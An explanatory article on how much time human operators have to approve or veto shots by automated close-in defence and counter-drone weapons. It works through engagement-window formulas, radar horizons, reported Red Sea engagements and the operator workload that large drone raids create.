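# Human supervision of automated counter-drone and close-in defence weapons

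## What close-in defence and counter-drone systems are, and what the operator does

Close-in defence weapons protect one ship, vehicle or base against incoming missiles, rockets, mortar shells or drones. Most combine a radar, a computer and a gun or missile launcher, and many can find a target, aim and fire without a person triggering each shot. A person still switches the weapon on, sets the limits within which it may fire, and watches it. Depending on the weapon and its setting, it either waits for a person's consent before each engagement or goes ahead unless a person stops it.

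### The family

Point defence protects a single ship or site, while area defence covers a city, a border or an army on the move. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cites as an example of point defence the American Phalanx gun, which guards the area around a ship or base, and as an example of area defence Israel's Iron Dome missile batteries, which can cover a city.

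The typical point-defence weapon at sea is the close-in weapon system (CIWS), such as Phalanx or the Dutch Goalkeeper. The guns reach only a few kilometres, so they engage whatever the ship's longer-range missiles have missed. Armies use the same kind of gun on land to shoot down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases. The land version of Phalanx, Centurion C-RAM, engages only incoming projectiles, while the ship version can also fire at fast attack boats. SIPRI attributes this difference mainly to the greater risk on land of hitting the wrong thing.

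Tanks and other armoured vehicles carry a much smaller system of this kind, the active protection system, which detects an incoming anti-tank rocket and fires a small rocket or a shotgun-like blast at it. Short-range air defence systems protect troops and installations against aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles. One example is the Russian Pantsir, which has guns and missiles on one vehicle.

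Counter-drone systems are the newest and least uniform of these systems. They find and identify uncrewed aircraft with some combination of radar, cameras and radio receivers, and stop them with jammers, guns, missiles or interceptor drones. They exist partly because older weapons cope badly with small, slow targets. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of twenty-eight air defence systems, cites press reports that Pantsir vehicles in Libya struggled to intercept such drones and that drones destroyed some of the vehicles.

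Weapons of all these kinds can work in two ways. Hard kill means destroying or damaging the incoming object with bullets, a missile or, in a few recent systems, a laser. Soft kill means disrupting the object's guidance while leaving it intact. Against a missile, that may mean jamming its seeker or disguising the ship's radar signature. Against a drone, it usually means jamming the radio link to the pilot or the satellite signals the drone navigates by. The drone may then land, hover, fly home or carry on, depending on its programming. Radio jamming has little effect on a drone that steers by its own camera or takes its commands through a fibre-optic cable, which is one reason armies with jammers also buy guns.

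The distinction also matters for the operator, and the argument about human control is mostly about hard kill. A jammer activated at the wrong moment can cause real trouble and may also cut friendly radio links, but a gun fired at the wrong moment can kill an aircraft's crew, and its falling shells are a further hazard.

### Where the weapons came from, and who has them

Automatic aiming is older than automatic firing. In the Second World War, American naval gunners with the Mark 14 sight followed an enemy aircraft by hand, while the sight corrected for the distance the aircraft would cover before the shells arrived. Bell Laboratories and the Radiation Laboratory at MIT went further during the war with the Mark 56, which SIPRI counts as the first automatic air defence system. Radars and computers have improved a great deal since then, but according to SIPRI the operating principle has not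 changed.

The modern ship gun traces back to 1967, when Soviet-supplied Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying anti-ship missiles. A missile that skims the sea comes over a ship's horizon late, so the crew has little time to respond. Navies were already worried that their reaction time and firepower did not match the threat, and according to Bode and Watts, the loss of the *Eilat* made that worry acute. The US Navy accepted Phalanx into service at the end of the 1970s. By 2017 its makers had produced more than 850 for over twenty states.

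Automated air defence as a whole is far more common than that. SIPRI's 2017 survey found that at least 89 countries had automatic air defence systems, and 63 of them deployed more than one type. The figure covers every range, from ship guns to missile batteries that reach hundreds of kilometres, so it is not a count of countries with close-in weapons. Bode and Watts cite an estimate that more than 45 states have a total of 2,000 shipborne close-in systems. SIPRI identified only ten countries that had developed or bought vehicles with active protection. These numbers predate the drone warfare in Ukraine since 2022, and today's would probably be higher.

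### One engagement, step by step

Take a frigate with a Phalanx-type gun, and a missile coming in low over the water.

The radar sends out pulses and picks up their echoes. One echo means little (it could be a wave or a bird), but a series of them lets the computer estimate the object's position, speed and direction. That running estimate, together with any identity the system has assigned to the object, is called a track. Every later step, and everything the operator sees on the screen, is based on the track, so if the track is wrong, what the operator sees is wrong too.

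Classification comes next, and on a close-in weapon it is crude. SIPRI lists three tests for Phalanx, which are whether the object is getting closer, whether it will hit the defended point if it keeps to its predicted path, and whether its speed is within a preset range. For the second test, an object at distance *r* that flies in a straight line at an angle *θ* off the direct line to the ship will pass the ship at a distance of *r* sin *θ*. An object 5 kilometres out and half a degree off will pass within about 44 metres, which for a frigate is close to a hit. At 20 degrees off, it will pass 1.7 kilometres away.

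None of the three tests identifies the object. A friendly aircraft flying straight towards the ship passes the first two, and only the speed limits can then prevent the gun from firing at it. People can adjust those limits by hand, so part of the classification is a human decision made before the object appeared.

Speed and heading are poor ways to identify small drones, which may fly no faster than a large bird and can circle or hover for minutes before they attack. Counter-drone systems therefore rely more on cameras and radio signals, and often on a person who looks at the camera images.

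A further check for aircraft is identification friend or foe (IFF). The defender's equipment sends a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft with working equipment and the right codes replies automatically. A valid reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because it may be a civilian aircraft without military equipment or a friendly one whose equipment is broken or wrongly coded. As SIPRI notes, IFF can in practice positively identify only friends, and it is uncommon on close-in weapons. Operators also give many air defence systems the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft, which the systems use to mark out zones where it is safe to fire.

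If there are several threats, the software ranks them. Close-in weapons generally engage the one that will strike soonest. Iron Dome predicts where each rocket will land, which shows whether it is worth intercepting. If a ship has more than one defence, the next step is to choose a missile (at longer range), a decoy or the gun for the target. A gun that works alone, with its own radar, skips this step.

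The weapon then fires, and the radar keeps tracking the target for the last step, assessment. A missile that a gun hits a few hundred metres from the ship may keep coming, whole or in pieces, so the system has to establish whether it is still approaching. If it is, the gun needs to keep firing, and if not, it can turn to the next target.

### What happens when the operator does nothing

The sequence up to firing can be the same whether or not a human has to approve the shot. In approval mode, also called human-in-the-loop, the weapon fires only after a person authorises that engagement. In supervised automatic mode, or human-on-the-loop, it fires as soon as the target meets the preset conditions, unless a person stops it. Both modes give the operator a screen and a way to prevent the shot, so an observer might not be able to tell which mode is on.

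Approval mode and supervised automatic mode differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. The operator may be busy with another track, still thinking, wounded, or assuming that a colleague has dealt with the threat. If this happens while the missile is closing on the frigate, the gun engages it in supervised automatic mode, but in approval mode the gun does not fire and the missile hits the ship.

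If the target is a friendly jet that the system has wrongly classified, rather than a missile, and the operator again does nothing, the system shoots at the pilot in supervised automatic mode but not in approval mode.

Neither mode is safer in general. The choice of mode determines, before any target appears, which of two mistakes will follow if human input fails. A captain who expects missiles and has kept his own aircraft well away has good reason to choose supervised automatic fire, but the commander of a battery next to a civilian air route has good reason to avoid it. SIPRI assumed that close-in weapons normally run in supervised automatic mode because they are the last line of defence, but it found too little public information on the rules to compare them in detail. It wrote that the choice for longer-range systems, such as the American Patriot, depends on the threat and the circumstances.

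An operator in approval mode may be able to do more than approve or refuse an engagement. SIPRI uses the term "decision leverage points" for the places in the sequence where an operator can still influence what the system does. The operator might, for example, correct the identity of a track or send the weapon to a different target. In supervised automatic mode, once a target has met the conditions, the operator may only be able to stop the firing.

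There is less agreement on the labels than on how the systems work. Bode and Watts use a five-step scale of human control on which a program that selects the target and then needs human approval counts as on-the-loop. SIPRI would call that in-the-loop, as Bode and Watts do themselves in a table of the engagement sequence a few pages later. The two authors argue that when the system runs at machine speed, approval becomes in practice a veto with a time limit, because the operator can do little more than react to what the software proposes. That is a fair point about the quality of the decision, but the default still differs from that of a veto, because the gun does not fire unless the operator approves.

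Official statements can also blur the line between approval mode and supervised automatic mode. Lord Astor of Hever, answering for the British Ministry of Defence in 2014, said that even with weapons like Phalanx "a human is required to authorise weapons release". This could mean that a person consents to each engagement, as in approval mode, or that someone switches the gun to automatic for the next hour, as in supervised automatic mode. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the Pentagon's clearer definition, under which an autonomous weapon is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A ship's gun in supervised automatic mode is therefore an autonomous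 weapon under this definition, and navies have had such guns for more than forty years.

In a third case, nobody can intervene in an individual shot. Active protection systems on tanks are the clearest example. A rocket fired from across a street arrives in a fraction of a second, and SIPRI found that all seventeen models it examined were built to run the whole sequence alone, because a person has far too little time to authorise the shot or even supervise it. The crew can only control when the system is active, by switching it off if something seems wrong. When Israel's Trophy system is mounted on an uncrewed vehicle, published details suggest that it shuts down if the link to its remote operator fails.

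A weapon can end up in this third case without anyone designing it that way. A ship's gun in supervised automatic mode has a stop control, but if the missile crosses the gun's range before the operator can recognise the track and reach for the control, the operator cannot change that engagement. Whether this happens depends mostly on the target's speed and the distance at which the radar first detects it.

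## How much time one incoming target leaves for a human decision

Four numbers give a fair estimate of how long an operator has to decide: the target's speed, its distance when the system recognises it, the distance at which the defender must hit it, and the speed of whatever the defender fires. For realistic targets, the estimate ranges from a fraction of a second to about a minute and a half.

### The decision window

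Suppose a target flies straight at a ship at speed *v*, and the ship's gun has to hit it no closer than distance *K*. A shell with average speed *u* needs *K*/*u* seconds to get that far. The target keeps flying in the meantime and covers *v* × *K*/*u*. The gun therefore has to fire while the target is still farther out than *K*, at the distance

*F* = *K* + *vK*/*u* = *K*(1 + *v*/*u*).

Any later shot meets the target too close to the ship. If the system recognises the target at distance *R*, the target takes (*R* − *F*)/*v* seconds to fly from there to *F*. The machine uses some of that time itself, to confirm the track and swing the gun round. What remains is the decision window:

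window = (*R* − *F*)/*v* − machine delay.

Recognition here means only that the system is tracking an object and has flagged it as a possible threat. Working out whose it is and deciding whether to fire must both happen in the time left after recognition.

The cases below use round numbers for illustration and exclude any machine delay. They assume a shell that averages 1,000 m/s (Phalanx shells leave the barrel at about 1,100 m/s and then slow down).

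| Target | Speed *v* | Recognised at *R* | Hit no closer than *K* | Last moment to fire *F* | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsonic anti-ship missile | 300 m/s | 5 km | 1 km | 1.3 km | about 12 s |
| Supersonic anti-ship missile | 800 m/s | 5 km | 1 km | 1.8 km | 4 s |
| Attack drone, seen early | 50 m/s | 4 km | 1 km | 1.05 km | about 59 s |
| Small drone, noticed late | 35 m/s | 500 m | 150 m | 155 m | about 10 s |

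The small drone leaves less time for a decision than the subsonic missile, even though it flies at less than an eighth of the speed, because nobody noticed it until it was 500 metres away.

A rocket-propelled grenade leaves much less time than any of these. Fired from 100 metres at 300 m/s, it arrives in 0.33 seconds, and a human could use only what remains of that after subtracting the time the machine and the interceptor need.

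A ship can gain a little time by letting the missile come closer before hitting it, but debris may then reach the ship. With *K* at 300 metres instead of 1 kilometre, the subsonic missile leaves about 15 seconds instead of 12. In Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, former US Navy captain Carl Schuster said that large pieces of a destroyed missile can fly up to 500 metres and that from about 200 metres they can penetrate the unarmoured parts of a ship. He estimated that about 2% of a subsonic missile's debris might reach the ship, against up to 70% for a faster missile. Waiting is therefore riskier with faster missiles, which also leave the least time for a decision.

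The interceptor's speed hardly affects the time for a human decision when a gun fires at a drone, but it matters more when the interceptor is itself a drone. An interceptor drone averaging 80 m/s would have to launch while the 50 m/s attacker was still 1.6 kilometres away, which cuts the decision time from 59 seconds to about 47.

The formula also assumes that the first shell is enough to stop the target, but a gun like Phalanx needs a burst. Schuster estimated that the gun fired for two to three seconds in the engagement Lendon reported. If a burst of that length has to end by the time the target reaches *K*, the window shrinks by the same amount, leaving one or two seconds in total for the supersonic missile. A real drone may circle before it attacks, which gives the operator longer to look at it, and a real missile may weave, which makes it harder to hit.

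### Why the recognition distance varies so much

A radar beam travels in a nearly straight line while the Earth curves away beneath it, so a low-flying missile stays hidden until it comes over the horizon. RF Essentials' *How do I calculate the radar horizon for a surface-based radar* gives the standard formula, which adds the radar's distance to the horizon to the target's. Each of the two distances is √(2*kr*·*h*), where *h* is the height, *r* is the Earth's radius (6,371 km), and *k* is usually 4/3, because the atmosphere bends the beam slightly downwards. With those values filled in, and the heights in metres, it becomes

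*d* ≈ 4.12(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) km.

A radar 20 metres above the water can thus detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres. At 300 m/s the missile is then 92 seconds away. If the system recognised it at that moment and the gun had to hit it at 1 kilometre, the window would be about 88 seconds, or about 32 seconds for the 800 m/s missile. The windows in the table are only 12 and 4 seconds because they assume a smaller *R*.

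A taller mast adds little warning time because the distance to the horizon grows only with the square root of the radar's height. Doubling that height to 40 metres adds less than 8 kilometres, or about 25 seconds. Putting the radar in an aircraft adds much more. From 3,000 metres up, the horizon for the same missile is about 235 kilometres away, which is 13 minutes of flight. If the aircraft passes its track to the ship, the crew can start judging the missile long before their own radar could detect it.

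Outside warning can also be useful when it is less specific than a track. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded an American carrier group in the Red Sea, told CBS in early 2024 that his crews would detect a surveillance drone and a missile attack would follow five or ten minutes later. A crew cannot identify a missile before it is launched, but it can get people off the open deck and establish where its own aircraft are. The warning does not give the crew more time to decide once the missile is on its way, but it leaves them less to do in that time.

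The horizon is an upper limit, and ships often fall well short of it. The sea reflects radar pulses as well, so the weak echo of a small missile has to stand out from a lot of clutter, and the computer needs several echoes before it has a track it can trust. The Goalkeeper's search antenna turns once a second, so four echoes in a row take about three seconds. An antenna that turned once every five seconds would need fifteen, and in that time a 300 m/s missile flies 4.5 kilometres. (Radars that steer their beams electronically avoid much of this delay, since they can look at a suspicious spot again immediately.)

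On land, something usually blocks a radar's view before the horizon does. If a radar is on a 5-metre mast and there is a line of 15-metre trees 500 metres away, a drone flying at 30 metres behind the trees stays hidden until it is 1,250 metres from the radar. If the drone flies at 50 m/s and the gun has to hit it at 1 kilometre, the window is 4 seconds, compared with 59 seconds for the same drone over open ground. Even in plain view, a small drone may go unrecognised for a while, because it looks much like a bird on radar and software that discards birds may discard it too.

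### How long people take

A person who only has to press a button when a light comes on takes about a quarter of a second. With several lights and a separate button for each, the time rises to perhaps half a second, and it keeps rising as alternatives are added. Psychologists call these simple and choice reaction time. Both describe someone who is waiting for the signal and already knows what it means, so they are minimum times for a weapon operator. A grenade launched at a tank from 100 metres away would travel about 75 metres before a crewman who saw the launch could press a button, even if he made no judgement first.

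Judging a track takes much longer. Some of the best recent figures come from American destroyers in the Red Sea, where the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, fired ballistic missiles at ships. In *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*, Rev's transcript of the CBS broadcast in which Miguez spoke, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper said the missiles travel at about 3,000 miles an hour (1,340 m/s) and a destroyer captain has about 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot one down. Commander Justin Smith of the USS *Mason* gave the same range and said his ship detects the missiles one to two minutes before they would arrive.

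A minute or more of warning shrinks to 9 or 15 seconds because two flight times must be subtracted from it. Written out, (*R* − *F*)/*v* is *R*/*v* − *K*/*v* − *K*/*u*. The first term is the missile's flight time from recognition to the ship. The second is the missile's flight time from *K* to the ship, and the third is the interceptor's flight time out to *K*. Suppose the ship detects the missile one minute out and the crew wants to hit it at 25 kilometres with an interceptor that averages 1,000 m/s. The interceptor needs 25 seconds to get there, and the missile would then be about 19 seconds from the ship, so 16 of the 60 seconds remain for the decision. The 25 kilometres is a guess, but any similar figure gives a similar result.

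*USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024) reports that Commander Jeremy Robertson's crew had to establish whether the missile was coming at them and whether they could reach it, and make sure that nobody was out on deck. Robertson said this took between nine and 20 seconds "from start to finish". CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission* adds that crews often have to choose the weapon within seconds.

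These are officers' accounts to reporters, and nobody has published timings to support them. The accounts agree, though, and they describe people making decisions about targets that flew much faster than the supersonic missile in the table. This was possible because the ships detected the missiles from roughly 80 to 160 kilometres away, if Smith's one to two minutes and Cooper's speed are right, and because the decision was easy, since nothing friendly comes down on a ship at that speed. The ten seconds reported for flight PS752, an airliner that an Iranian air defence unit shot down in 2020, fall within the range the American officers gave, but that crew had a much harder decision to make.

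Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Enhancement of C-UAS through Advanced Human-Computer Collaborative Command and Control Mechanism*, timed a counter-drone command system in field exercises. Software found and classified the drones and proposed a response, while a commander reviewed the identification and chose what to do. In the simplest exercise, the system detected a single drone 5 seconds after take-off and identified it 10 seconds later. The commander decided within another 2 seconds, about 12 seconds after detection.

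A harder exercise used drones that navigate by measuring their own motion and need no radio signal. The time from detection to decision was 19 seconds for the first drone and 22 to 25 seconds for two later groups. The commander took about nine of the 19 seconds for the first drone, with five spent reviewing the identification and four choosing a response.

These times probably reflect favourable conditions, since the system's designers ran the tests, the commander was expecting an attack, and all the drones that appeared were targets. The paper also reports some numbers carelessly. Its text gives the detection range for the first drone as 1.85 kilometres, while its table gives 2.85. Only the second figure makes sense, because the drone was approaching and the system identified it later, at 2.5 kilometres.

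The exercises did not include drones whose status was in doubt. *Integrating Counter-UAS Systems into the UTM System for Reliable Decision Making* (Shoufan and Alkadi, 2021) examines how to distinguish lawful civilian drones from others where drones have to broadcast an identity. The defender checks whether the broadcast is authentic, whether the identity is registered and still valid, and whether the drone has permission to be in that place at that time. A database makes all of these checks quick if everything works.

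As with IFF, a missing answer proves little, because a transmitter or receiver may have failed or someone may have forgotten to update the register. Shoufan and Alkadi therefore add enquiries to the drone's operator or the authorities before the defender decides whether to tolerate the drone, stop it at once or stop it after a delay. They tested the scheme only in simulation and did not measure how long people take, but if an enquiry requires a phone call, it can easily take a minute. A military unit that has to ask its neighbours whether the drone overhead is theirs has the same problem.

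The identification time to compare with the window therefore depends on the target and on whether the attack is expected. Ten to twenty seconds seems realistic for an expected attack by an unmistakable target, but identifying a drone that might be friendly could take several times that.

### How long the machine takes

A Goalkeeper reportedly takes 5.5 seconds from automatic detection to destroy a missile flying at twice the speed of sound. The engagement begins when the missile is 1,500 metres away and ends with its destruction at 300 metres. At about 680 m/s, the missile covers those 1,200 metres in under two seconds, which leaves more than three seconds between detection and the start of the engagement. The figures also imply that the missile was only about 4 kilometres away when the Goalkeeper detected it.

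An operator who had to approve this engagement could do some of the thinking while the machine confirmed the track and aimed. The formula subtracts the machine's full delay, so it slightly understates the time available for the decision. But once the gun is ready, the target covers 680 of the 1,200 metres in which the gun can engage it for every second the operator hesitates.

Drone sensors also add delay. *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System(s) (C-UAS)*, a survey of the technology (Wang, Liu and Song, 2020), describes software that could recognise a drone from less than a quarter of a second of sound. But sound takes about a second and a half to travel 500 metres, and in that time a drone approaching at 35 m/s covers about 50 metres.

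The countermeasure may be the slowest part of a counter-drone engagement. In Zhao and colleagues' single-drone exercise, jamming stopped the drone about 13 seconds after the commander's decision. In the exercise with self-navigating drones, the commander decided at 31 seconds and the system stopped the first drone 58 seconds later, at 89 seconds. A fully automatic system would have saved only the roughly nine seconds the commander used. A base in that position would gain more from a faster weapon than from removing the commander.

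### The USS *Gravely*

The Red Sea campaign also included an engagement at very short range. CENTCOM's *Houthis fire anti-ship cruise missile toward Red Sea* (2024), the official American statement, says that the destroyer USS *Gravely* shot down one anti-ship cruise missile late on 30 January 2024, with no damage or injuries. It does not name the weapon the ship used.

The rest comes from officials who spoke anonymously. CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* cites four who said that the missile came within a mile and that the ship used its close-in gun, the first time an American ship had needed one since it began intercepting Houthi missiles. Earlier interceptions had taken place at eight miles or more. A senior defence official then confirmed the use of Phalanx to Military Times for *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). These accounts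 are decent evidence that the ship used the gun and that the rough distance is right, though no one has confirmed either on the record.

Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, puts the speed of Houthi cruise missiles such as the Al Mandeb 2 at around 1,100 km/h (about 305 m/s). Schuster estimated that the intercepted missile was travelling at 600 miles an hour (about 270 m/s) and was about four seconds from the ship when the gun destroyed it. At either speed, a missile covers a mile in five to six seconds. The estimates are consistent if the missile was a mile away when the gun opened fire and the burst lasted about two seconds, but this sequence is a reconstruction.

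The four seconds are the time left after the missile was destroyed, not the time the crew had to decide. The decision time depends on when the crew first recognised the missile, which nobody has disclosed. If the gun had to hit the missile at 1.6 kilometres, recognising it at the radar horizon, 28 kilometres out, would have given the crew about a minute and a half before the last moment to fire. Recognising it at 5 kilometres would have given them 11 seconds.

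Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain whom Military Times consulted, suggested that a sea-skimming missile might have stayed hidden until it was well inside the range of the ship's larger missiles. He also thought the crew might have already fired at it with the five-inch gun and missed, in which case they had recognised the missile some time before Phalanx fired. The official would not explain why the missile got so close, and none of these accounts gives Phalanx's control mode. The engagement shows that ships do sometimes need their last layer of defence, but it doesn't show whether a person could have approved the shot.

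### Where approval fits, and what a veto changes

To compare people with targets, it helps to turn the formula round and ask how far away the system must recognise a target for approval to be possible. If the person needs *h* seconds and the machine *m*, the distance is

*R* = *F* + *v*(*h* + *m*).

If the person takes 15 seconds, in the middle of the range that Robertson gave, and the machine takes 3, the 50 m/s drone has to be recognised at about 2 kilometres and the small 35 m/s drone at about 800 metres. The subsonic missile has to be recognised at 6.7 kilometres and the supersonic one at a little over 16. A rocket-propelled grenade would have to be recognised at more than 5 kilometres, several times as far as one can be fired.

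Some threats are therefore too fast for human approval. The grenade is clearly one of them, and better screens or training won't change that. The supersonic missile is almost too fast when a gun works alone. A ship with good long-range sensors might detect the missile at 16 kilometres, which is inside the radar horizon, but if the gun's own radar picks it up at 4 or 5 kilometres, the operator has less than 15 seconds.

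Whether the subsonic missile leaves enough time for a human decision depends on how far away it is when it is recognised. At 5 kilometres, the crew is a few seconds short. At 10 kilometres, it has about 26 seconds beyond the time the machine uses, which is plenty if the crew knows where its own aircraft are.

Lack of time is a poor argument against requiring human approval for a lone, slow drone detected early. The drone in the table leaves 59 seconds, and the slowest decision in the field exercises came 25 seconds after detection. The operator therefore has time to check the camera image again, provided they are paying attention when the track appears and do not have several other drones to judge in the same minute. The time may be too short if identifying the drone requires a telephone call, or if a jammer or laser needs a minute to stop it.

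The small drone noticed at 500 metres fails the test by about 300 metres. Fifteen extra seconds of human time cost only 525 metres of sensor range at that speed, against 12 kilometres for the supersonic missile. A base that says it has no time to approve shots at small drones may therefore be describing where it put its cameras and radars. (If there is a wood in the way, it may have no better place to put them.)

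Militaries that find the window too short usually turn to supervised automatic mode, in which the operator can only veto an attack. The weapon no longer waits for the operator to decide, so it can start firing earlier and perhaps have time for a second burst.

Giving the operator a veto instead of requiring approval adds no decision time and may reduce it. An operator who must approve can decide up to the last moment at which firing still helps, while one with a veto has only until the gun opens fire, which may well be earlier. If the gun fires at 2 kilometres on the subsonic missile recognised at 5, the operator has 10 seconds to prevent the first shot, compared with 12 seconds in approval mode. The operator can still cut the burst short after that, but a Phalanx fires 75 shells a second, and nobody can recall those already in the air.

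If the operator needs 15 seconds to recognise that the track is a friendly aircraft, a 10-second veto window does not protect its pilot. Programming the gun to hold fire until the last useful moment would give the operator two more seconds, but would lose the early shots that were the reason for choosing supervised mode.

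## How simultaneous attacks exhaust an operator who must approve each shot

An operator has 59 seconds to decide whether to fire at a lone drone that the system recognises at 4 kilometres. If twenty such drones arrive together, the operator has the same 59 seconds to decide on all of them, and can run out of time even if the drones are slow and each would be easy to judge alone.

### The queue

If targets arrive at an average rate of λ per second and each approval takes *s* seconds, the operator receives an average of λ*s* seconds of work every second. When λ*s* exceeds 1, work arrives faster than a single operator can do it, and a queue builds up.

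If each approval takes 10 seconds, about as long as the commander needed for the first self-navigating drone in Zhao and colleagues' exercises, the operator can approve shots at only five of the twenty drones in time. The fifth approval comes at 50 seconds, and the sixth would come at 60, one second too late. In approval mode, the weapon does not fire at the other fifteen drones.

The operator copes much better when the same drones arrive further apart. If one arrives every 8 seconds, λ*s* is 1.25 and the operator starts to fall behind immediately, but each drone waits only 2 seconds longer than the one before. The first to slip through is the 26th, more than three minutes into the raid, so a raid of 25 drones would end before any got through.

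An average below 1 is no guarantee of safety either, because drones rarely arrive at even intervals. For targets that arrive at random and approvals of fixed length, queueing theory gives an average wait of

λ*s* × *s* / 2(1 − λ*s*).

With 10-second approvals, the average wait is 5 seconds when λ*s* is 0.5, 20 seconds at 0.8 and 45 seconds at 0.9. A drone in the example can wait at most 49 seconds, so at 0.9 many would get through even though the operator keeps up on average.

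An operator can also approve more shots if the system recognises the drones earlier. At 50 m/s, each extra 500 metres of recognition range gives one operator time to approve a shot at one more drone. To approve all twenty alone, the operator would need the system to recognise the drones at about 11 kilometres.

### What each remedy costs

Four operators could approve all twenty drones in 50 seconds, spending 10 seconds on each drone. This doesn't reduce scrutiny, but it requires four trained people on watch at all times and a clear division of the sky among them. Without that division, two operators may work on the same track while each assumes that someone else has the next one.

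Approving the whole group at once takes much less time than approving each shot. A commander who looks at a group of twenty drones for 20 seconds before approving it gives each one an average of one second of attention. That may be enough when all twenty fly in from enemy territory at the same speed and height and no friendly aircraft are flying. It is riskier when the objects are grouped only because they appear close together on a screen. If one track in a hundred is actually friendly, and such errors are independent, a group of twenty has about an 18% chance of containing at least one friendly aircraft.

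Software that ranks targets doesn't increase the number of shots an operator can approve, but it can make better use of those approvals. Suppose a subsonic missile that leaves 12 seconds to respond appears together with a drone that leaves 59. The operator has time for both only if they start with the missile. In the raid of twenty, good software might pick out the five drones heading for the fuel store. The operator never looks at the other fifteen, so if the software has ranked one of them wrongly, nobody will notice the error until that drone hits something.

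With automatic fire and a veto, the operator still has time to examine only five of the twenty aircraft, and the weapon can fire at the other fifteen without anyone having examined them. If one of the twenty is friendly and nothing on the screen suggests which, the chance that the operator examines it in time is at most one in four. In approval mode, the weapon would not fire at that aircraft if the operator never got to it.

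Automatic fire may also stop fewer drones than its advocates expect. Suppose the only weapon is a gun that can hit drones between 1 and 2 kilometres away, and the twenty drones cross that distance in 20 seconds. If the gun takes 4 seconds to aim at and destroy each drone, it stops five, the same number that the lone operator can approve. Removing the operator's approval would not stop more drones in this case unless the base also got more guns.

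### Duplicate tracks and separate screens

Allowing 10 seconds per approval assumes that the operator sees one track per drone and can act on it directly. With several sensors, one drone may appear as a radar track, a radio detection and a camera alert, and the operator has to work out that all three come from the same object. In Shephard's *Creating a decision advantage*, an interview sponsored by the defence company L3Harris, company representative Shand describes systems that generate ten alerts for one object. He adds that operators often have other duties, such as watching security systems and communications networks.

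Tom Konicki, a director at Honeywell Aerospace, told Military Times that some counter-drone operators have to watch six to eight separate screens. His company sells software for merging such feeds, so he has a reason to describe the problem at its worst.

A source with less at stake supports them. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examined how American soldiers defended bases in Iraq, Syria and Jordan in 2023 and 2024. The soldiers had to monitor several interfaces, and their 1990s-era radar software could require up to 14 menus and clicks to launch an interceptor. Older radars also showed dozens of false tracks.

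If fourteen clicks at one second each were added to the 10 seconds of judgement in the example, the operator would finish two drones out of twenty instead of five. False tracks also take up time, even though nobody fires at them. Dismissing a dozen at 3 seconds each would use 36 of the 59 seconds, leaving time for two approvals. Better software could therefore let one person handle more drones without taking any decision away from that person.

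### The case commanders make

In early 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini was responsible for capabilities and requirements in the Pentagon's office for countering small drones. According to ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI*, a reprint of a Defense Department news release, he told reporters that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". He said policy required a person somewhere in the decision cycle to authorise the engagement. But he expected swarms of hundreds and potentially thousands of drones, and to handle them he wanted a system that could either propose solutions to the operator very quickly or "operate within a set of parameters".

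Those requests are quite different, because a system that proposes a weapon for each target shortens *s* but still needs the operator's approval, while one that operates within parameters fires without that approval.

Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who directed Pelini's office in 2021, made a similar case in August 2025 as head of the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command. Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* paraphrases him as wanting future defences to be trustworthy enough to destroy drones and missiles without involving a human. The article quotes him asking for a system that could identify the threat and then "auto-select the right interceptor", and promising to "push the boundaries on that". A system could identify the threat and select the interceptor but still wait for a person's consent before firing.

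*Gainey addresses 2025 SMD Symposium* (Cutshaw, 2025), the Army's own account of Gainey's speech, mentions using artificial intelligence in battle management to reduce soldiers' mental load, and does not mention removing human approval. Defense One also reports that Gainey thought adding sensors, intelligence and people was more important than relying on autonomous weapons alone. Adding people provides more operators, and adding sensors can allow earlier recognition, so both help with the queue in approval mode.

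Automating the choice of interceptor alone would have cut the commander's time per approval in Zhao and colleagues' exercise from nine seconds to five. At that speed, one operator could approve eleven of the twenty drones instead of six.

Grigoraș and Mușat, of Romania's Land Forces Academy, propose roughly this division of work in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements*. They argue that handling tracks one by one overloads operators and prevents a defence from engaging several targets at once. Under their proposal, people make the final decision on identification, and the system chooses and runs the interception. They describe this as taking the human out of the loop, but if the weapon fires only at tracks a person has just confirmed as hostile, the arrangement is closer to approval mode with a shorter *s*.

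Their paper offers an argument but no measurements. It also claims that interception would be "completely free of human error", but the software could still merge a pilot's track with a hostile one after the operator's confirmation, causing the weapon to fire on the pilot's aircraft.

### Raid sizes and arrival rates

Recent raids have been large. In March 2026, Russia launched 948 drones at Ukraine within 24 hours, in waves of 392 and 556, according to Ukrainian figures in Dnevnik.hr's Croatian news report *Rusija lansirala gotovo 1000 Geran dronova na Ukrajinu* (2026). The Kyiv Independent's *Record number of Ukrainian drones launched at Russia* (2026) describes a larger Russian attack on 13 and 14 May, with 1,567 drones and 56 missiles. Russia claimed to have intercepted 1,336 Ukrainian drones overnight on 16 November, and Moscow's mayor said about 600 had headed for the region around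 the capital, but the newspaper could not verify the Russian figures.

Iran began attacking the United Arab Emirates after the United States and Israel struck Iran on 28 February 2026. By 3 March, the Emirati defence ministry had counted 812 drones, according to ARY News' *UAE defence ministry says majority of 186 Iranian missiles intercepted* (2026).

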